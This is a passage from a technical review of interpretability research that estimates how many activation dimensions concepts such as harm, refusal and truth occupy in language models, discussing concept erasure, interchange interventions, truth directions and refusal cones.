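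Even a one-dimensional edit can affect related concepts. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measured this by erasing one concept with LEACE and checking how much harder another became to predict. They found that erasing an unwanted concept after separating it from the information needed for a task raised accuracy on the worst-affected group by about 22 percentage points on average, with similar leakage.

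Among the eleven harms, removing the direction for one can partly remove another. The directions for fraud and threats have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so removing the fraud direction shortens the difference between threats and harmless text to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ of its original length. If the activations are noisy, threats would then be harder to detect, even though the edit was meant only for fraud.

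### Concepts that survive within subgroups

A label can also be present in every subgroup even when it is absent on average. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) builds on a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that truth probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Truth seems to occupy a plane, with one direction that tracks truth for all statements and another that reverses under negation.

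Suppose true and false statements differ by $t + s$ when affirmative, as in "Paris is in France", and by $t - s$ when negated, as in "Paris is not in Spain". In an even mixture, the overall difference in means is $t$, so removing one dimension guards the label. But true affirmative statements still differ from false ones by $s$, and true negated statements from false ones by $-s$, so a probe trained on either group alone would succeed. Erasing truth within both groups takes two dimensions. If $t$ were zero, the overall means would already be equal and the erasure rank would be zero, even though truth would be easy to read within each group.

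He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this conditional leakage and prove that it's sometimes unavoidable. Let $Z$ be the label to erase and let $W$ divide the texts into two subgroups, 0 and 1. The covariance between the activations and $Z$ splits into three terms:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, Z) = (1-a)\,c_0 + a\,c_1 + a(1-a)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Here $a$ is the share of texts in subgroup 1, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the covariances within the subgroups, $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the frequencies of $Z$ in each, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the average activations. Erasing $Z$ overall makes the left side zero. If $Z$ is more common in one subgroup and the subgroups still have different averages, the last term is not zero, so at least one of $c_0$ and $c_1$ must be nonzero to cancel it. A linear classifier can then predict $Z$ within that subgroup.

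For example, suppose half of a set of comments are about politics and half about sport, and 80% of the political comments are toxic but only 20% of the sports ones. Toxic comments are then 80% political and non-toxic ones 20% political, so topic alone would put their averages 0.6 of a topic difference apart. If an edit makes the averages equal and leaves the topic difference the same size for toxic and non-toxic comments, then within each topic, toxic comments must end up on average 0.6 of that difference further towards sport than non-toxic ones. A classifier that knows the topic can detect this gap.

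He and colleagues tested real data from image models, not language models. In chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with about 11% of those without a tube. After LEACE erased the presence of a tube, classifiers that were not given the diagnosis predicted the tube less accurately than the diagnosis alone would have. Among images with the same diagnosis, however, classifiers could still detect the tube. The same kind of leakage occurred in all four models they tested on photographs of faces, across 85 pairs of attributes.

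They also propose a version of LEACE that removes the label's signal within each subgroup, which removes at most two dimensions when there are two subgroups. It recovered most of the main-task accuracy that LEACE had lost, and its conditional leakage was similar to LEACE's when they included nonlinear classifiers. By the same reasoning, erasing a yes-or-no label can require removing as many dimensions as there are subgroups. For example, a researcher would have to remove eleven dimensions instead of one to erase the difference between harmless text and each of the eleven kinds of harm, such as fraud and threats.

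All of these linear guarantees apply to the texts used to fit the eraser. He et al. show that, on new data, the squared difference that remains between class averages, after rescaling, grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. This difference could be large with the few dozen examples typical of studies of value concepts. If a probe still finds harm in new texts after a one-dimensional edit, the cause may be an inaccurate estimate of the direction rather than a second dimension of harm.

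## How many directions change what the model does

If a probe can detect fraud from an activation, the activation contains information about fraud, but later layers may not use that information to produce the model's answer. To count the dimensions a behaviour depends on, researchers have to change the activation and measure whether the behaviour changes.

In an interchange intervention, the change comes from a second text. Researchers run the model on two matched inputs and record an activation from each, $x_A$ and $x_B$, at the same layer and position. They choose a subspace, replace the part of $x_A$ inside it with the corresponding part of $x_B$, and let the later layers run as usual. The edited activation is

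$$x' = x_A + P(x_B - x_A),$$

where $P$ projects onto the subspace. If $r$ is the response they measure, the share that transfers is

$$R = \frac{r(x') - r(x_A)}{r(x_B) - r(x_A)}.$$

The denominator is the effect of replacing the whole activation. A value of 1 means the subspace accounts for all of that effect, and 0 means it accounts for none.

Suppose a model gives a warning whenever the projection onto the shared harm part $p$ is high, and names the crime as fraud whenever the projection onto fraud's private part is high. If we copy the $p$ component from a harmless text into a text about fraud, $R$ is 1 for the warning and 0 for the name. Adding fraud's private part to the copied subspace raises $R$ for the name to 1 and leaves $R$ for the warning at 1, so the warning uses only one dimension, although a probe could read eleven.

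### The moral subspace in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson used this method to compare refusal and moral judgment in OLMo-3, with 42 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had similar wording but different moral content. For example, one asked for help embezzling an employer's funds and the other for help managing them honestly. The subspaces consisted of the first 1, 3, 8 or 16 principal components of the differences between moral and neutral texts. The two measured responses were the projections of the activation just before the model's reply onto a refusal direction and a moral-judgment direction.

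| Components copied | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying random directions had almost no effect. Copying a single harm direction (the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests) gave a transfer of 0.33 to refusal, slightly more than copying all 16 moral components together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to little in the moral subspace besides harm.

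The first row also shows that a component can explain the most variance and still have little effect on the model's responses. The first component contains about 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral texts, yet copying it hardly changed either response.

Refusal may use more than one dimension. About 76% of the effect on refusal came from outside the 16 moral components, and the experiment did not count the dimensions there. Inside the moral subspace, directions other than harm may also matter. With the harm direction removed, the subspace kept about half its effect on refusal, but this remainder was too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

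The sample of 42 pairs is also too small to confirm the difference between the two responses. In a direct comparison, moral judgment exceeded refusal by 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would settle the question. The sample combines an original set of 23 pairs with 19 new ones, and refusal levelled off in both sets. But the values for moral judgment come from the same pairs each time, so the repetition tested only the refusal curve.

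Both responses are internal projections rather than replies. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a graded series, so there was little refusal behaviour to measure.

### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The other models in the study don't all follow OLMo-3.

| Model | Refusal | Moral judgment | Refusal, harm direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
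| OLMo-3, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, refusal relied on the moral subspace as much as moral judgment did. As a control, Reblitz-Richardson built a four-dimensional harm subspace and found that it captured 21% of the moral directions behind Llama's refusals, no more than the 24% a sentiment subspace captured. This supports the view that those directions represent more than harm.

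Qwen falls in between. Its refusal used more than the harm direction, but with 19 pairs the gap between refusal and moral judgment could be anything from −0.04 to 0.25. GPT-OSS, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was not given an interchange test. Its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction while the model was reasoning, and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. These cosines measure similarity between directions, so they don't establish what refusal in GPT-OSS depends on.

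The choice of layer also matters. Reblitz-Richardson compared Llama and OLMo-3 at layer 12 because Llama's refusal decision seems to be fixed before layer 16, after which copying in harmless content no longer has a consistent effect. Llama still differs from OLMo-3 at layer 12, but the gap between judgment and refusal in OLMo-3 is only 0.10 there, compared with 0.42 at layer 16.

### Truth and negation

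Researchers have studied truth in more detail than any value concept. It is the well-studied concept closest to deception, but a speaker can be wrong without deceiving anyone and can mislead people with true statements.

In Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's two-dimensional account, true and false statements differ by $t + s$ if they are affirmative and by $t - s$ if they are negated. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, from July 2026, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.98 on new affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. A direction fitted to both kinds had an AUC of 0.95 on the negated statements.

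The two differences had a cosine of −0.415. If $t$ and $s$ are at right angles, then

$$\frac{\|t\|^2 - \|s\|^2}{\|t\|^2 + \|s\|^2} = -0.415,$$

which makes $s$ about 1.56 times as long as $t$. The part that reverses is therefore the larger one. This explains another of the study's results, in which the first principal component of a mixed set of differences had a cosine of 0.96 with the polarity direction and only 0.16 with the general truth direction. Someone who kept just the first component would have kept the direction that fails to tell true from false across both kinds of statement.

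This is good evidence that a linear probe needs two dimensions to represent truth and its interaction with negation in this model. The evidence concerns what a probe can read, and the pattern could be specific to the layer or the prompt. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. They also found that a simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct changes the directions and how well they generalise.

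### Whether "true" and "false" are opposites

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* found that the "true" and "false" directions were not exact opposites. Exact opposites would have a rank of one, but the effective rank, a count of dimensions that allows for unequal components, averaged 1.93 across 16 models with the study's own probe and 1.73 with a more standard one.

Each direction separates one class from all other statements, including a third class about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." This third class affects the result. Suppose true statements are at $t$ and false ones at $-t$, so that they are exact opposites, while statements about invented things are at $n$, at right angles to $t$. With equal numbers in each class, the differences in means are

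$$d_{\text{true}} = \tfrac{3}{2}t - \tfrac{1}{2}n, \qquad d_{\text{false}} = -\tfrac{3}{2}t - \tfrac{1}{2}n.$$

If $n$ is $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $t$, the cosine between the two directions is −0.5 instead of −1, even though truth and falsehood lie on a single axis, because both directions include the contrast with invented things. The study is therefore good evidence that the three classes span at least two dimensions, but weaker evidence that truth and falsehood alone do.

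It also tested whether the "true" direction affects the model. The researchers cut each statement off just before its ending, as in "The city of Riga is in", and moved the activation along that direction. They compared the change in probability for the correct ending with the change for a random ending of the same length. The standardised effect was 0.44 for the study's own probe, 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' method and 0.16 for the difference in means. The test did not include the "false" direction, so the result shows only that at least one direction affects the model.

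### A dimension that depends on what the model knows

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also argues that truth takes more dimensions when the model doesn't know the facts. It used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and took the first principal component of the differences between their activations, without centring them. It compared this axis with a linear probe trained on whole activations.

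| Statements | Pairs | AUC of the axis | AUC of the probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact's statements, while it got the common facts right. The study interprets the wider gap as a sign that truth is more spread out for unfamiliar facts. But the gap grew by only 0.011 between the first two rows, and the first row has just 45 pairs. The much larger increase in the last row came from mixing different kinds of statement. The study also reports that, within a family of models, the gap widens as the share of unknown facts rises, which supports the claim better.

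A more basic problem with treating the gap as a number of dimensions is that a linear probe also projects each activation onto a single direction. The gap therefore shows that the first principal component isn't the best direction for detecting truth, and the gap could be large even if one direction carried the entire signal.

The gap also depends on the full stop at the end of each sentence, where the researchers measured activations. Without it, the last token was the answer itself, such as "star" or "planet", and the average gap over six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked almost one-dimensional, but the researchers attribute this to the identity of the answer word, which they could already detect before the first layer processed the sentence.

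*The Confidence Manifold* reports a different count for whether an answer to a question is correct. It used a method like PCA that picks components by how strongly they vary with the label. In every model, detection was best with two to eight components and got worse with more. In GPT-2, for example, the AUC fell from 0.76 with three components to 0.62 with 32. The paper explains that extra components add noise when the number of labelled examples is fixed, so the best number should depend partly on how many examples there are. Within the chosen subspace, checking whether an activation was closer to the average for correct answers or the average for incorrect ones worked about as well as a trained probe. The boundary between the two is flat, so the result depends only on the activation's projection onto one direction. A subspace of two to eight dimensions can therefore be best for estimating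 a direction even if the concept doesn't need all of those dimensions.

### Truth cones

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for several directions that could each change a model's answers. They asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models whether simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals were true, and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. A concept cone is the set of all combinations

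$$\lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

leaving out zero, where the $v_i$ are directions at right angles to each other. The $\lambda_i$ can't be negative because the reverse of a direction should have the reverse effect.

The search adjusts the $v_i$ to meet three goals. Adding a direction to the activations should make the model answer "Yes" to a false statement, removing it should make the model answer "No" to a true one, and neither change should have much effect on its responses to unrelated instructions. The researchers then sampled 64 directions from each cone and measured the share of correct answers that became wrong.

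| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

In the three larger models, nearly every direction in a five-dimensional cone changed the model's answers. The search stopped at five dimensions, so larger cones might also work. In the smallest Gemma model, the effect fell sharply after two dimensions. One direction was enough to change almost every answer in all five models, so the extra dimensions offer other ways to produce the effect but aren't needed for it.

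The directions may not represent truth, either. "Yes" always meant "true" in these prompts, so a direction that made the model more likely to say "Yes" would meet the first two goals. When the researchers lifted the restriction on answers, models sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein", which is as consistent with a general tendency to agree or disagree as it is with a representation of truth. Prompts in which "No" was the right answer to a true statement would help distinguish these explanations.

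Yu and colleagues argue that the extra directions capture structure that the difference in means misses. In Gemma-2-9B, the first direction of each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference in means, while the others had cosines of a few billionths. Random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would typically have cosines of 0.01 to 0.02. The much smaller values probably come from how the search constructs the directions, so they aren't evidence that the model keeps these directions separate. The researchers also could not find meanings for the individual directions.

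### From a cone to a number of dimensions

Several directions at right angles can change a model's answers even if the model uses only one. Suppose the tendency to answer "Yes" depends only on the projection onto a direction $g$, and that

$$g = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_4 + v_5}{\sqrt{5}}.$$

Each $v_i$ has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with $g$, so adding any of them makes "Yes" more likely, though it takes about 2.2 times the strength needed along $g$. Every combination in the cone also makes "Yes" more likely. If the combination has length one, its $\lambda_i$ add up to at least 1, so its cosine with $g$ is at least $1/\sqrt{5}$. The cone therefore has five dimensions even though only one direction, $g$, affects the later layers.

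The same argument applies to more than five directions. A hundred directions at right angles to each other could each have a cosine of 0.1 with $g$, and each would work at ten times the strength needed along $g$. So the size of the cone depends on how far a researcher can push an activation before the model's output breaks down.

Removing a direction seems to be a harder test, because if ordinary activations vary only along $g$, removing one $v_i$ takes away just a fifth of that variation. But removal sets the projection to zero rather than to its usual value. If true and false statements have similar positive projections onto $v_i$, removing it makes "No" more likely for both. Yu and colleagues tested removal on true statements, where this shift would count as a success.

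Experimental evidence also suggests that different directions can produce the same behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if later layers don't respond to a direction, adding it to a steering vector doesn't change the model's output. They added random perpendicular vectors to the difference-in-means vectors for five traits, including truthfulness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. For truthfulness, the model's output changed by about 0.09 standard deviations on average, well below the 0.2 they treat as negligible.

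They also compared the difference in means with the first principal component of the same activations. The two had similar effects even when their directions were quite different, with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32. However, two vectors that each have little effect would also appear equivalent, which makes this result less convincing. The researchers also didn't test the perpendicular vectors on their own, so their experiment shows that a working direction can still work when irrelevant components are added to it, not that unrelated directions work.

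Research on refusal has followed a similar course. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that one direction controls refusal, and *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reported cones of up to five dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues regard these cones as real structure, and their argument is more careful than just counting the directions that work.

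They accept that directions at right angles may not be independent, because removing one in an early layer can weaken the other in later layers. They therefore call two directions representationally independent only if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still affected the behaviour. Removing more of them at once had a larger effect, which they take as a sign of distinct mechanisms. They also found input text that lowered the projection onto one of the directions, so these projections can change without anyone editing the activations directly.

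The failures also support this view. Yu and colleagues found no meaningful cone for sentiment, and not even one direction that worked properly for toxicity. These results would be surprising if the method produced cones regardless of the concept. They could also mean that the training goals suited yes-or-no questions better than film reviews or abusive text.

The independence test rules out cases in which one direction works by changing another, but the example with a single $g$ could still pass it. Suppose the later layers compute the projection onto $g$ and write the result somewhere else. Removing $v_1$ would then leave the projection onto $v_2$ unchanged, and removing both would have twice the effect of removing one. The directions would appear independent even though the model used only their sum. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may not capture fully distinct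 mechanisms, because they trained them all toward the same target responses.

For a stronger test, researchers could search ordinary texts for pairs of statements that differ along $v_1$ but not $v_2$, and for other pairs that differ along $v_2$ but not $v_1$. If copying each component between paired statements changed the answer in its own way, the model would be using two dimensions. If the projections always rose and fell together, or only their sum affected the answer, a count of two would reflect the edits researchers can make more than the dimensions the model uses.

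*The Confidence Manifold* comes closer to this test using distributed alignment search. This method trains a subspace so that the model's prediction reverses when the part of the activation inside the subspace is swapped between a correct and an incorrect answer. The paper reports that at most five dimensions were enough. Swapping has an advantage over adding a large vector because the swapped values come from real activations, but training the subspace to reverse the prediction creates a new risk.

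Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, but later layers would respond if it changed. Swapping in the incorrect answer's component along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ turns the correct answer's activation from $(1, 0)$ into $(0, -1)$. The prediction could change because the second entry is no longer 0. Swapping the whole activation would have no effect because that entry would stay at 0.

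Comparing each partial swap with a full one, as the ratio $R$ does in OLMo-3, would reveal this problem. Reblitz-Richardson also took the moral components from differences between texts rather than training them to change the response. The experiment is therefore less likely to find a subspace that works only artificially, but it could miss dimensions that the model uses if the moral texts don't differ along them.
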